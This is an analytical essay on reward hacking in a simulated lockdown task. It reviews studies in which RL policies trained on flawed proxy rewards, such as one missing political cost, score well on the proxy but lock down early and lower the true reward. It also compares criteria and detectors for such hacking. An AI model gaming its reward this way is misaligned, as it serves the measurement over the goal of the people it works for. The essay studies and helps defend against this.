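Some researchers avoid choosing weights in advance. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) applies multi-objective reinforcement learning to lockdowns and other interventions. The method keeps the goals as separate rewards instead of adding them into one number, so a decision-maker can compare the tradeoffs before choosing one. This would help with badly chosen weights, but not with a concern that nobody has written down as a goal.

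### Misweighting, ontology and scope

Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three types, which they explain with the example of road traffic.

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy covers the same concerns as the true reward but gives them different importance. If the true reward penalizes both long journeys and hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions, a proxy with too small a penalty on acceleration tolerates too much pollution.
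- **Ontological misspecification** means that the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept. A city might measure congestion by average speed instead of average journey time. The two usually agree, but if one car stops on the slip road and never joins the highway, average speed can rise while the people behind it don't arrive at all.
- **Scope misspecification** means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push the congestion into local streets.

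The lockdown proxy that gives too little weight to health is clearly a case of misweighting. The researchers classify the one that ignores political cost as ontological misspecification, which is harder to justify by their own definition. Average speed is a substitute for journey time, but the lockdown proxy leaves out political cost without substituting anything for it.

One could argue that a missing term is an extreme case of misweighting, because removing political cost from a sum gives the same formula as setting its weight to zero. But the definition of misweighting requires both rewards to capture the same concerns, and a formula that gives political cost no weight hardly captures it.

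The original label is also defensible. If the concept is "a good response to the epidemic", then one way to measure it uses health and the economy, and another uses health, the economy and politics. Liu and colleagues allow this reading by widening the definition to cover "different or incomplete features". However, the category now includes both measuring something badly and not measuring it at all, which are different mistakes.

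A designer can repair a misweighted proxy by searching for the right weights, but no choice of weights can recover the missing political term, at least as the 2022 paper describes it. That term depends on infections and restrictions together, and penalizes going up a stage more when the hospital is empty. A weighted sum of infections and restrictions adds the same penalty for going up a stage whether the hospital is empty or full. Raising the weight on restrictions would discourage early lockdowns, but it would discourage late ones just as much, including those that people would accept.

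Liu and colleagues' method that searches over the weights of known terms lost some of its advantage when they scored it with features missing from training, such as political cost. Their more general method, which doesn't assume the true reward is built from a known list of terms, held up better.

The missing political term would be clearer as a fourth type, called "omission". In the 2022 results as published, the true reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones, which suggests that misweighting is the milder fault. If the missing term counted as misweighting with a weight of zero, the figures would be two of five misweighted proxies and two of three ontological ones, and the pattern would be weaker. Even as published, the pattern is not strong evidence about the types in general, because the study tested only nine proxies in four environments.

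The simulated town allows a cleaner ontological test than the published one. Experimenters could train a program on the original health term, patients above capacity, and score it on infections. Both are reasonable measures of public health, but they diverge whenever the virus spreads widely without filling the hospital. Experimenters could introduce a scope error just as easily, for example by counting infections only among working adults or only in the first 60 days. Neither of the two published lockdown proxies contains a scope error.

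### What leaving out each term should favour

An experimenter can work out roughly what each omission should encourage before training. The predictions below come from the formulas, not from experiments. Results may differ because a learning program may fail to find the best policy for its reward, and chance differences between epidemics may hide a small advantage.

| Term left out | Policy the remaining terms should favour |
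|---|---|
| Health | No lockdown |
| Restrictions | A lockdown that never ends |
| Changes of stage | More frequent switching |
| Political cost | An earlier lockdown |

Without a health term, the proxy will almost certainly lead a government to stay at stage 0. All the remaining terms penalize restrictions or changes to them, so staying there scores 0 every day, and no policy can do better. Giving health too little weight, as in the misweighted proxy, should also favor fewer restrictions, but it may not change the policy. If the original weight of 0.4 fell to 0.2, a day at stage 4 would carry the same penalty as five patients above capacity instead of 2.5. A lockdown would still be worthwhile at either weight in an epidemic that would otherwise leave dozens of people without a bed. This may be one reason the misweighted proxy did no harm in the 2022 experiments.

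If the reward doesn't penalize restrictions, reopening brings no benefit and risks a second wave. How strict the permanent lockdown should be depends on the health term. Under the original formula, illness below hospital capacity carries no penalty and each change of stage subtracts 0.02, so the best choice is the lowest stage that reliably keeps the hospital from overflowing. If every infection counts, there is a reason to go all the way to stage 4, since the changes needed to get there subtract only 0.08 in total. A political term would delay such a lockdown until the epidemic became visible, and might make a permanent one unattractive if infections later became rare.

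The case for constant switching is weaker, because nothing in the other terms rewards a change for its own sake. Because of the exponent, alternating between stages 2 and 4 lowers the reward slightly more on average than staying at stage 3, by about 0.068 a day against 0.065. Switching becomes attractive when the ideal level of restriction lies between two stages. If stage 3 is slightly too loose and stage 4 is too strict, the policy can alternate between them, which lowers the reward by an average of about 0.083 a day. Random variation in the test results could also trigger changes that a penalty would suppress. Kompella and colleagues saw their learned policy move back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40 even with the penalty in place. They then tried letting it act only every three or every seven days.

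Political cost is the only term that penalizes a restriction more when there are few signs of illness. Without it, the reward only weighs restrictions now against illness later. Under the original weights, twenty days at stage 4 lowers the reward by 2 before discounting, as much as five patients above capacity for ten days. An early lockdown that prevents a larger overflow than that raises the total reward. If the reward also penalizes infections, an early lockdown may raise the total even when the hospital would have coped.

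Locking down early leaves most of the town without immunity. There is no vaccine, so the virus can return as soon as the government reopens, and a single early lockdown may only postpone the wave. If early lockdown scores well, it could be because the lockdown eliminated the disease, because the government reacted quickly to each new outbreak, or because the wave arrived after the run had ended. The last would be an artefact of the test, since a wave on day 130 doesn't affect the score of a 120-day run. A policy that was trained without political cost and locks down early should therefore also be tested on runs longer than those it was trained on, to see whether it controls the epidemic or only delays the wave until after scoring ends.

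## Training policies and reading what they do

When a learned policy scores badly on the true reward, either the proxy was wrong or the training failed. Training on the designers' own reward helps to tell these apart, because it shows how well a learning program can run the town when training and scoring use the same formula.

### Hand-written schedules to beat

Kompella and colleagues wrote three lockdown schedules by hand as baselines for the learned policy. In all three, the government moves from stage 0 to stage 4 once ten people have caught the virus, and stays there for 30 days. S0-4-0 then returns directly to stage 0. S0-4-0-FI, the fast incremental version, first spends five days at each of stages 3, 2 and 1, and S0-4-0-GI, the gradual version, spends ten days at each.

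The table gives the penalty for each schedule under the original reward, before discounting and without counting any patients. These figures hold if the schedule finishes within the 120-day run.

| Schedule | Days under restrictions | Average stage over 120 days | Penalty for restrictions and stage changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0-4-0 | 30 | 1.0 | 3.16 |
| S0-4-0-FI | 45 | 1.25 | 3.72 |
| S0-4-0-GI | 60 | 1.5 | 4.29 |

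The gradual reopening's restrictions lower the reward by 1.13 more than the abrupt one's do, so it scores higher only if it prevents more than about 28 patient-days above hospital capacity. In the simulations it led to the fewest deaths of the three. Slower reopenings made the peaks longer but lower, and under the gradual schedule the second wave stayed within hospital capacity. The team therefore used the gradual schedule as their main benchmark.

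They also approximated the early measures of Sweden and Italy. The Swedish policy moves from stage 0 to a mild stage 1 and stays there. The Italian policy, which uses a separate set of five stages, rises to the strictest and then eases back to stage 2. It led to fewer deaths and an only slightly longer epidemic than the Swedish policy, but the team point out that this comparison ignores economic cost.

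Later safety research also trained policies to imitate such schedules. In their 2025 work on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train their reference policy to copy the real-world strategies from the 2020 paper. Liu and colleagues describe a reference policy cloned from a mixture of realistic and hand-written runs.

### Training on the designers' own reward

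Kompella and colleagues trained their policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It stores past simulated days and reuses them for training, which saves simulation time. The critic uses these days to estimate the reward that will follow each possible stage change, and the actor shifts towards the changes with high estimates. A small bonus for unpredictable choices keeps the program trying alternatives instead of settling on the first lockdown that works reasonably well.

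Learning is easier because the critic receives the true infection counts, which the actor does not. These counts show an outbreak growing even when tests have not detected it, so the critic can estimate the value of an early restriction more accurately. The actor must still learn to choose restrictions from test results alone.

Each of the roughly one million training steps is probably one simulated hour, so training covered only about 350 epidemics. If a step were a day, the simulation alone would have taken about 170 hours on the team's single processor core, but they report four. The networks were also small, with two layers of 128 units according to the main text and one according to the appendix.

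The team then ran the learned policy in 30 epidemics with different random seeds and compared it with the gradual schedule. The learned policy did better on every measure they reported. Its higher total reward was expected, since training maximized it. The lower infection peak and death toll are more informative, because the original reward includes neither. The learned policy probably did better because it adjusts to the epidemic, whereas the hand-written schedule follows the calendar once it has started.

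The 30 seeds vary only the epidemic, so the results show that the learned policy worked reliably, but not that a second training run would have produced an equally good one. The team conclude that learned policies outperform those representing real countries, although the direct comparison they report uses only the gradual schedule.

Around day 40 the learned policy switched briefly between stages 3 and 4. A real government could hardly close and reopen every office within a few days, so the team tested whether the policy could manage with fewer decisions. They let it act only every three or seven days, without retraining it. It still performed well with the three-day interval and lost a little reward with the weekly one.

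The small loss is surprising, because a government that moves one stage a week needs three weeks to get from stage 1 to stage 4, nearly as long as an unrestricted epidemic takes to peak. The result suggests that a government can score well on the original reward, which penalizes illness only when the hospital overflows, without reacting very fast. It might have to react very fast if the reward penalized every infection.

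The learned policy also worked well in a town of 10,000 people, again without retraining. Reusing the policy saves computing time because the larger town is much slower to simulate.

Capobianco and colleagues repeated the training for the 2021 version of the simulator. The learned policy again beat the gradual schedule on all four measures they plotted (peak infections, patients above hospital capacity, deaths and total reward). This time it switched between stages 2 and 3 around day 40, one stage lower than before, and acting weekly worked as well as acting every three days. A less contagious virus would explain the milder restrictions, though the team had also changed the town and the networks.

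Even when nothing is missing from the reward, it can be hard to tell why a policy acts as it does. The team noticed that the policy waits at stage 2, or in the later version at stage 2 or 3, before reopening the school, which keeps the second wave under control. They leave open whether the school is the reason. We can't tell from a record of stages, because moving from stage 2 to stage 1 also ends mask-wearing and social distancing and reopens the hair salons. To find out, an experimenter would have to separate the school closure from the other restrictions and retrain the policy.

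### Training on the flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used a different algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It runs the current policy for a batch of simulated days, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, since a large change based on a few epidemics that happened to go well could ruin a working policy.

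The researchers wanted to know how the true reward changes as the program gets better at optimizing the proxy. They call this ability optimization power and define it as the range of policies the program can effectively search, which depends on the size of the network, the length of training, the available actions and the quality of the observations. In most of their experiments, they varied the size of the network, making the actor and critic wider and deeper together. Across their four environments, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

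In the later version of the lockdown task, the policy receives 312 numbers at each step and chooses among three actions. A network with two layers of 16 units therefore has about 5,300 weights, and one with two layers of 128 units has about 57,000. Both are tiny by the standards of modern AI, but even the smaller one can represent a fairly detailed lockdown rule.

For each network, the researchers trained a policy on the proxy and scored it on both the proxy and the true reward. When the proxy underweighted health, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. When the proxy left out political cost, the proxy reward rose with network size while the true reward fell. The researchers classify this fall as a phase transition, meaning it came suddenly at a certain network size and coincided with a change in behaviour.

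The harmless proxy is a partial control. If large networks were harder to train in this town, they should have lost true reward with both proxies. They lost it only with the proxy that lacks the political term, which suggests that the missing term caused the loss. The control is only partial because the two proxies also weight health differently. A cleaner control would train every network size on the true reward. If true reward then rose with size, a failure of training could hardly explain the fall under the proxy without the political term.

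### Why earlier restrictions score well

The change in behaviour is the one described at the start: the larger network raises restrictions sooner than the smaller one, and keeps both intensive-care use and the average stage low. It may seem odd that a government quicker to lock down ends up with fewer restrictions overall. The reason is that infections grow exponentially, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that infections double every four days without restrictions and halve every six days at stage 4, and that the government reopens when only five people are still infected. If it locks down at 80 infections, it needs four halvings, or 24 days. If it locks down eight days earlier, at 20 infections, it needs only two halvings, or 12 days. In general, each day of earlier action shortens the lockdown by

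halving time ÷ doubling time

which is 1.5 days here. The early lockdown is half as long, and far fewer people fall ill.

The same example shows why residents might object to an early lockdown. About 11 of the 20 people infected when it begins will develop symptoms, and on the simulator's figures perhaps one will need a hospital bed, roughly eleven days after infection. The hospital is probably empty when the offices close. If the lockdown begins at 80 infections instead, the first few critical cases may already have arrived.

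Pan and colleagues count the larger network's policy as a failure for this reason alone, since they say it is better for both the town's health and its economy.

Without the political term, the reward doesn't favor waiting, so a program that can recognize an outbreak from a few positive tests will act on them immediately. A smaller network may fail to distinguish the early signal from noise in the test results and act only when the outbreak is obvious. If so, it does better on the true reward because its slow reactions happen to match the public's.

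The change in behaviour is much starker in the traffic task. When average speed was the proxy for short journeys, the smaller networks merged their cars into the highway traffic, while the larger ones stopped them permanently on the slip road, a different kind of behaviour. In the lockdown task, both networks tighten restrictions during an outbreak and relax them afterwards, but they differ in when they start. "Phase transition" describes the sudden fall in score, but it makes the change in behaviour sound more dramatic than it is.

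A sudden fall in score can also come from a gradual change in timing. Suppose the political penalty stops once a certain number of patients are in hospital. A policy that acts a few days before that point incurs a penalty it would have avoided by acting a few days after, so a network that reacts only slightly faster could score much worse. To check for this, experimenters could plot both the day of the first restriction and the true reward against network size. If the day changes smoothly while the reward drops sharply, the sharp drop comes from the reward formula and not from the policy.

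### More testing, slightly lower true reward

Better information can make a program more capable, as a larger network can. To study this, Pan and colleagues raised the daily rate of random testing while keeping the proxy that leaves out political cost. At a rate of 10% instead of the standard 2%, for example, random testing would find almost half of the infected people who never develop symptoms, so the government would learn of an outbreak sooner.

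With more testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward tended to fall slightly. The fall fits the explanation above, because a government that detects outbreaks sooner can impose restrictions sooner, while the hospital is still empty.

But this is weaker evidence than the network-size result. Pan and colleagues' general finding is that more capable programs score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, and here only the true reward changed as expected. If better information did not raise the proxy reward, it is unclear whether it made the program more capable in the relevant sense. Perhaps the policies used the extra information to act earlier, which prevented infections but added days of restrictions, and the two effects cancelled out in the proxy. Separate figures for infections, restrictions and political cost would show whether this happened.

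The experiment could also have changed the true reward itself. If the political term depends on reported cases, more testing lowers the penalty for an early lockdown, which would raise the true reward. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which signs of illness the term uses before interpreting a small change in the true reward.

### How much weight the results can bear

Pan and colleagues assembled a set of policies to test ways of detecting bad ones. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. For the proxy without political cost, this left 13 policies, trained with networks of different sizes, and six of them were problematic.

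The labels are relative, so they show that some policies did clearly worse than others, but not how bad the worst ones were for the town. Leaving out the ambiguous policies also makes the two groups look more distinct than they would in the full collection. This is sensible when building a test for detectors, but without the policies in between, the set cannot show whether the true reward falls in one jump.

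The researchers averaged each policy's score over 32 simulated epidemics of 200 steps, which makes the scores fairly precise because it cuts the random error to less than a fifth of that in a single epidemic. Averaging does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two networks of the same size, trained with different random seeds, can end up with different policies, and one may happen to restrict early. The paper does not report how many times the researchers trained each size. If they trained each size only once, chance differences in training near the supposed threshold could create a jump or hide one.

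Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are not always more capable, so they varied training time in the Atari game, the precision of control in the traffic task and the quality of observations in the lockdown task as well. The evidence from the simulated town therefore covers only network size and testing.

Pan and colleagues always enlarged the actor and the critic together, so their results don't separate the effects of the two on how early lockdowns begin. A larger actor can represent more complicated rules, while a larger critic can estimate the delayed effects of a restriction more accurately. The critic may well be what leads to earlier lockdowns, because the benefit of an early restriction arrives weeks later and is easy to underestimate. Larger networks may also need a different learning rate, the setting that controls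 how far each update moves the weights, and a badly chosen rate can make a large network perform like a small one.

Measuring capability by the proxy reward each policy achieves would be more direct. Two networks of very different sizes would then count as equally capable if they achieved the same proxy reward. An experimenter could plot true reward against proxy reward for every trained policy, whatever its size, training time or testing rate. If the policies with the highest proxy reward consistently have the lowest true reward, then better optimization of the proxy is lowering the true reward.

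In earlier work with the original reward, Kompella and colleagues made their policy less capable by letting it act only once a week. Experimenters could also apply this limit to a policy trained without political cost, which would require no new networks. If early restriction lowers that policy's true reward, the limit should raise the true reward and lower the proxy reward. This result would be stronger evidence than a comparison between separately trained networks, because the policy would stay the same.

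### What later studies have repeated

Later training runs have reproduced the central result. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a lockdown proxy, and it earned a lower true reward than the policy they used as their standard. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained again on the proxy that leaves out political cost and found the same problem.

Their setup differs from the 2022 one. They used PPO with a single network size, two layers of 128 units, and runs of 192 steps. Each of the 100 updates used 3,840 steps, or 20 complete epidemics, for a total of about 2,000 epidemics. They trained less than Laidlaw and colleagues had, so they checked that the proxy still consistently led to reward hacking. They averaged their main results over three random seeds.

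They also started each training run from the reference policy instead of from random weights. The starting point can determine whether a flaw in the reward shows up. In a toy task about watering tomatoes, the same researchers had to start from random weights because a program that started from the reference policy never found the flaw. In the lockdown task, the program started with a passable imitation of real-world strategies and training on the proxy still led it away from them, so the failure in the simulated town is not just a result of starting from an untrained policy.

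However, their policy keeps restrictions high even when infections are low, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger network restricts early but has a low average stage. Both would incur a political penalty, but the first also does more economic damage. The difference could come from the starting policy, the training settings or the reward weights. Anyone citing these studies should not treat "restricts too early" and "never reopens" as the same finding.

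The 2025 study also has some evidence on training length, which Pan and colleagues did not vary in the lockdown task. Its researchers corrected the proxy with feedback generated from the true reward, then trained policies on it for longer than usual. The true reward stayed the same or improved in the lockdown and traffic tasks, but eventually got worse in the blood glucose task. So in the simulated town, more optimization does not seem harmful in itself once the reward is close enough to the true one.

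Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the size of the lockdown network, so the claim that more capable programs do worse in this town still depends on the 2022 experiments.

In their 2026 study of reward specification, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared reward formulas without training a policy on each one. They judged each formula by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the ranking under the true reward. They chose this method partly because training any policy in these environments takes a lot of computation and finding the best possible one is intractable. This is a reasonable way to compare formulas, but it can miss the kind of failure that Pan and colleagues found. The 500 runs came from policies at various points in their training on the true reward. Such policies may rarely lock down while the hospital is empty, so a formula that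 wrongly favours doing so could still rank the runs well.

A well-equipped laboratory could repeat the network-size experiment. One of the 2025 trainings used 384,000 simulated days, which would take about 65 hours on a single processor core at the speed Kompella and colleagues measured for a town of 1,000. Training each of ten network sizes five times on the proxy and five times on the true reward would produce 100 policies and take about 6,500 core-hours, or a little over four days on a machine with 64 cores. For each policy, the experimenters should report the day of the first restriction and the number of people in hospital that day, to show whether larger networks really do lock down before there are visible signs of illness.

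## Deciding whether a learned policy has hacked its reward

A policy trained on a flawed proxy will usually earn less true reward than it could have. Whether this shortfall counts as reward hacking depends on what the experimenters compare the policy with. In the lockdown task, researchers have compared such policies with less capable ones trained on the same proxy, with a policy that people already consider acceptable, and with the best policy they could find.

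### Three criteria

In the table, *T*(π) is the average true reward that a policy π earns and *P*(π) is its average proxy reward.

| Criterion | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | *P*(more capable) > *P*(less capable), but *T*(more capable) < *T*(less capable) | Pan and colleagues |
| Base policy | *P* and *T* are positively correlated under a base policy *b*, but *T*(π) < *T*(*b*) for a policy π trained on *P* | Laidlaw and colleagues |
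| Optimality | *T*(best policy for *P*) < *T*(best policy for *T*) | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025 |

The formula directly translates the capability pattern that Pan and colleagues describe in words. The criterion requires only two policies trained on the same proxy, with no outside standard. But it doesn't show how bad the more capable policy is. Suppose a small network scores −3 on the true reward, a large one scores −4, and an imitation of real governments scores −12. The large network meets the criterion even though it scores far better than the imitation. The criterion can also miss a very bad proxy. If even the smallest network fully exploits the flaw, the true reward is low at every network size, so it doesn't fall as size increases.

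Laidlaw and colleagues wanted their definition to exclude rewards that nobody would call proxies, so they required a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward. This rules out the negative of the true reward. A program trained on that would do terribly, but it wouldn't be hacking, because the designers made no reasonable attempt to capture their goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also wanted to avoid setting too strict a standard for proxies. Under an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is a multiple of the true reward, and hardly any real proxy meets that condition.

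The base policy's true reward is also the threshold for hacking. If training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward, the designers would have done better to keep the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it falls below this threshold. Training only approximates an optimal policy, so an experiment without any hacking doesn't prove that the proxy is safe. Longer training or a larger network might still produce a policy that hacks it.

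The optimality criterion is the strictest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) use it to define a misspecified reward, and treat "reward hacking" as an informal name for the resulting failures. The inequality sets no minimum loss, so a proxy is misspecified whether it reduces the town's true reward slightly or severely.

In practice, a policy trained directly on the true reward stands in for the best possible policy, but it may score lower than the best. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato-watering task, policies trained on the true reward reached a median score of 8.54, while policies trained on the flawed proxy, with a penalty for straying from the base policy, reached 9.17.

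### How a well-correlated proxy goes wrong

For the base-policy criterion, the correlation between proxy and true reward is the ordinary statistical one, calculated over the days that the base policy produces:

*r* = average of [(*P* − mean of *P*)/σ*ₚ* × (*T* − mean of *T*)/σ*ₜ*]

Here *P* and *T* are the two rewards for a single day, and σ*ₚ* and σ*ₜ* are their standard deviations under the base policy. A value of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

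Which days go into this average depends on the occupancy measure of the base policy. The occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over days *t* of γ*ᵗ* × [1 if the state is *s* and the action is *a* on day *t*, otherwise 0]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is then the sum of μ(*s*, *a*) times the reward for *s* and *a*. Training changes the shares but not the reward for each kind of day.

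An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows how this can go wrong. It sorts the days in town into four kinds. The proxy and true rewards agree on three kinds and differ on the fourth, when the government imposes strict restrictions while no illness is visible, because only the true reward includes political cost.

| Kind of day | Proxy reward | True reward | Share under base policy | Share after training on proxy |
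|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible illness, no restrictions | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Visible illness, strict restrictions | −3 | −3 | 29% | 10% |
| Visible illness, few restrictions | −5 | −5 | 20% | 0% |
| No visible illness, strict restrictions | −1 | −6 | 1% | 60% |

Under the base policy, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.97, so anyone who checked the proxy against records of that policy would conclude that the proxy was excellent. More records of the same kind would hardly change that conclusion, because the flaw shows up on only one day in a hundred.

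The proxy penalizes a strict lockdown in a healthy-looking town much less than an outbreak, so training moves the policy towards such lockdowns. The average proxy reward improves from −1.88 to −0.90, but the average true reward falls from −1.93 to −3.90 and the correlation drops to 0.44.

A high correlation after training does not prove that the policy is good. Suppose the trained policy also avoided the remaining 10% of days with visible illness, and spent 40% of its time without restrictions and 60% in early lockdown. The correlation would then be exactly 1, because only two kinds of day would remain and both rewards would be lower on the same kind. The average true reward would be −3.60, far worse than under the base policy. Correlation ignores the average levels of the two rewards, so a policy can add a large political cost to every day without lowering the correlation.

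For each network size, Pan and colleagues compared a policy from the first 1% of training with the one that had achieved the highest proxy reward, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward from 30 runs of each. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high. It was negative in only one task, the traffic merge with average speed as the proxy, yet true reward fell in other tasks too.

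The base-policy criterion also accepts any positive correlation, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.05 qualifies, though few designers would trust it. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation in all five of their environments, including the lockdown task, but a study that reports only that the correlation is positive doesn't show how reasonable the proxy looked before training.

### Applying the criteria to the lockdown results

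Laidlaw and colleagues trained each kind of policy with five random seeds and report the median true reward. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds. The last column rescales the scores so that the base policy gets 0 and the policy trained on the true reward gets 1.

| Policy | True reward | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | 0 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −1.80 |
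| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 ± 0.83 | 1 |

The policy trained on the proxy clearly hacked its reward under the base-policy criterion. Its median is 17.3 points below the base policy, about two and a half times the standard deviation across seeds. The proxy is misspecified by an even wider margin under the optimality criterion. The capability criterion cannot be applied because Laidlaw and colleagues trained only one size of network for this task.

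The criteria disagree about less extreme policies. A policy that scored −11 would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it would beat the base policy. But training on the true reward achieves −2.65, and this policy would gain only 13% of that improvement. An official choosing between this policy and current practice would care about the comparison with the base policy, while a researcher who wants to know how much damage the missing term does would care more about the gap from −2.65.

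A policy that scored −3 would be hard to classify by the optimality criterion. Its score is below −2.65, but by less than half the standard deviation across seeds. The criterion therefore needs a margin, which experimenters should choose before they see the results.

The base-policy result also depends on which policy the experimenters choose as the base. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy imitates real government strategies and hand-written schedules, which is sensible because a new system would have to improve on existing practice. But those strategies do poorly on the true reward. The base policy's penalties total 4.6 times those of the policy trained on the true reward, so the threshold is lenient.

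A different mixture would move the threshold. The policy at −11 would count as reward hacking if the base policy scored −5, while even the policy trained on the proxy would not if the base policy scored −35. The base policy also affects the correlation, since one that often locked down early would produce many days on which the two rewards disagree, making the proxy look worse from the start. Experimenters could address this by reporting the result for two or three base policies, such as an imitation of real governments, the gradual reopening schedule and a small network trained on the same proxy.

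### Detecting hacking without the true reward

All three criteria require the true reward, which a real government wouldn't have. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could find bad policies by their behaviour alone. They gave it a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. For the lockdown task, the trusted policy was a small network with two layers of 16 units, and the detector had to pick out the problematic policies from the labelled set of 13.

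The detectors measure how differently the two policies act. On each day of a run under the unknown policy, the detector compares that policy's probabilities for lowering, keeping or raising the stage with the probabilities the trusted policy would have had in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

½ × sum over actions of (√*p* − √*q*)²

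where *p* and *q* are the two policies' probabilities for an action. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they have no action in common. If the trusted policy lowers, keeps and raises the stage with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the unknown policy with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the distance is about 0.24. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two.

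The researchers scored each policy by the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of its daily distances. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, for which guessing gives 50%. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so the percentages can be converted into counts of correctly ranked pairs. The last column is derived from the F-1 scores that Pan and colleagues also report, which combine missed cases and false alarms at the best possible cutoff.

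| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the right order | False alarms when catching all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence | 45.2% | 19 of 42 | 5 |
| Mean Hellinger distance | 59.5% | 25 of 42 | 4 |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 88.1% | 37 of 42 | 1 |

The two detectors based on the mean perform close to chance. The detector based on the range does much better, perhaps because the policies differ on only a few days. If the distance is 0.24 on ten days out of 200 and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.012, while the range is 0.24. An early lockdown would produce this pattern, since the unknown policy would raise the stage on a few days when the trusted policy would have waited.

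The range detector's five mistakes all come from one acceptable policy, which it rated as more suspicious than five of the six problematic ones. Someone inspecting the policies from most to least suspicious would therefore have reached this acceptable policy second.

With so few policies, chance could also explain part of the result. A detector that assigned scores at random would put at least 37 of the 42 pairs in the right order about once in 90 attempts, and Pan and colleagues report three detectors. The range detector did less well on one of the traffic tasks, with an AUROC of 57.1%. The mean-based detectors, which were nearly useless for lockdowns, reached 88.9% on another traffic task. Someone without access to the true reward therefore wouldn't know which detector to trust.

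The lockdown test also can't show whether a detector is responding to hacking or to network size. The trusted network was small, and true reward fell as networks grew, so a detector that only distinguished the behavior of large networks from that of small ones could have done well. Experimenters could check this by adding large networks trained on the true reward. These should also behave differently from the trusted policy, because they are much better, but a useful detector would not flag them.

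Laidlaw and colleagues take a more mathematical approach. They prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy can gain or lose relative to the base policy:

(*T*(π) − *T*(*b*))/σ*ₜ* ≥ (1/*r*) × [(*P*(π) − *P*(*b*))/σ*ₚ* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is the sum of μ*π*²/μ*b* over all state-action pairs, minus 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved on the base policy and can't have hacked its reward.

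In the four-day example, χ² is about 35, and almost all of it comes from the kind of day whose share rose from 1% to 60%. The formula then gives a maximum loss of 0.98 standard deviations of true reward, and the actual loss is 0.96. So a correlation of 0.97 gives little protection against such a loss once a policy spends most of its time in situations that were rare before.

The formula would be difficult to use on a real system. Estimating the correlation *r* requires at least a sample of true rewards, and the formula applies only if the learned policy does nothing that the base policy never does. The divergence is also hard to measure because the town has so many possible states. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell which of the two policies produced a given day. Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer and still found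 no situation in the lockdown task that was entirely new to the base policy, but they caution that it may have been undertrained or unable to recognize rare events. A small estimated divergence is therefore weak evidence that a lockdown policy is safe.

### What has reduced hacking in the simulated town

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent hacking by penalizing the policy during training for moving away from the base policy. Penalizing changes in action probabilities achieved almost nothing. Weak penalties left the hacking in place, strong ones led back to the base policy, and the best median was −12.20, against −12.26 for the base policy. Two policies with similar action probabilities can produce very different outcomes because one early move up a stage can alter the epidemic for weeks. Penalizing changes in the states the policy visits worked better. With a penalty based on KL divergence,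 the best median was −10.24, about a fifth of the way from the base policy to the result of training on the true reward. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which was 0.12. A strength of 0.006 gave −58.08, worse than no penalty. The chi-squared version's best median was slightly lower, at −10.68, but its median beat the base policy at six of the seven strengths tried, which makes it the safer choice when the true reward isn't available to choose the strength.

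Liu and colleagues chose their method's main setting, an assumed correlation of 0.7 for the lockdown task, without looking at the true reward. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the worst plausible true reward and remained competitive on the actual one. In the linear version of the method, the worst-case reward used in training contains only the proxy's terms, so it gives political cost a weight of zero. The preference-based repair of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is not limited to those terms, so it can add what is missing. In each round, they compared each of 79 runs of the current policy with each of 79 runs of the base policy, for a total of 6,241 pairs. At a minute per pair, a person would need more than 200 hours for two rounds. After two rounds, the repaired reward led to substantially better lockdowns than every alternative they tested, including a penalty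 on visited states. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the base policy, but only if the answers about the pairs contain no errors. This would rule out reward hacking by the base-policy criterion, but it would not show how far the policy is from the best.

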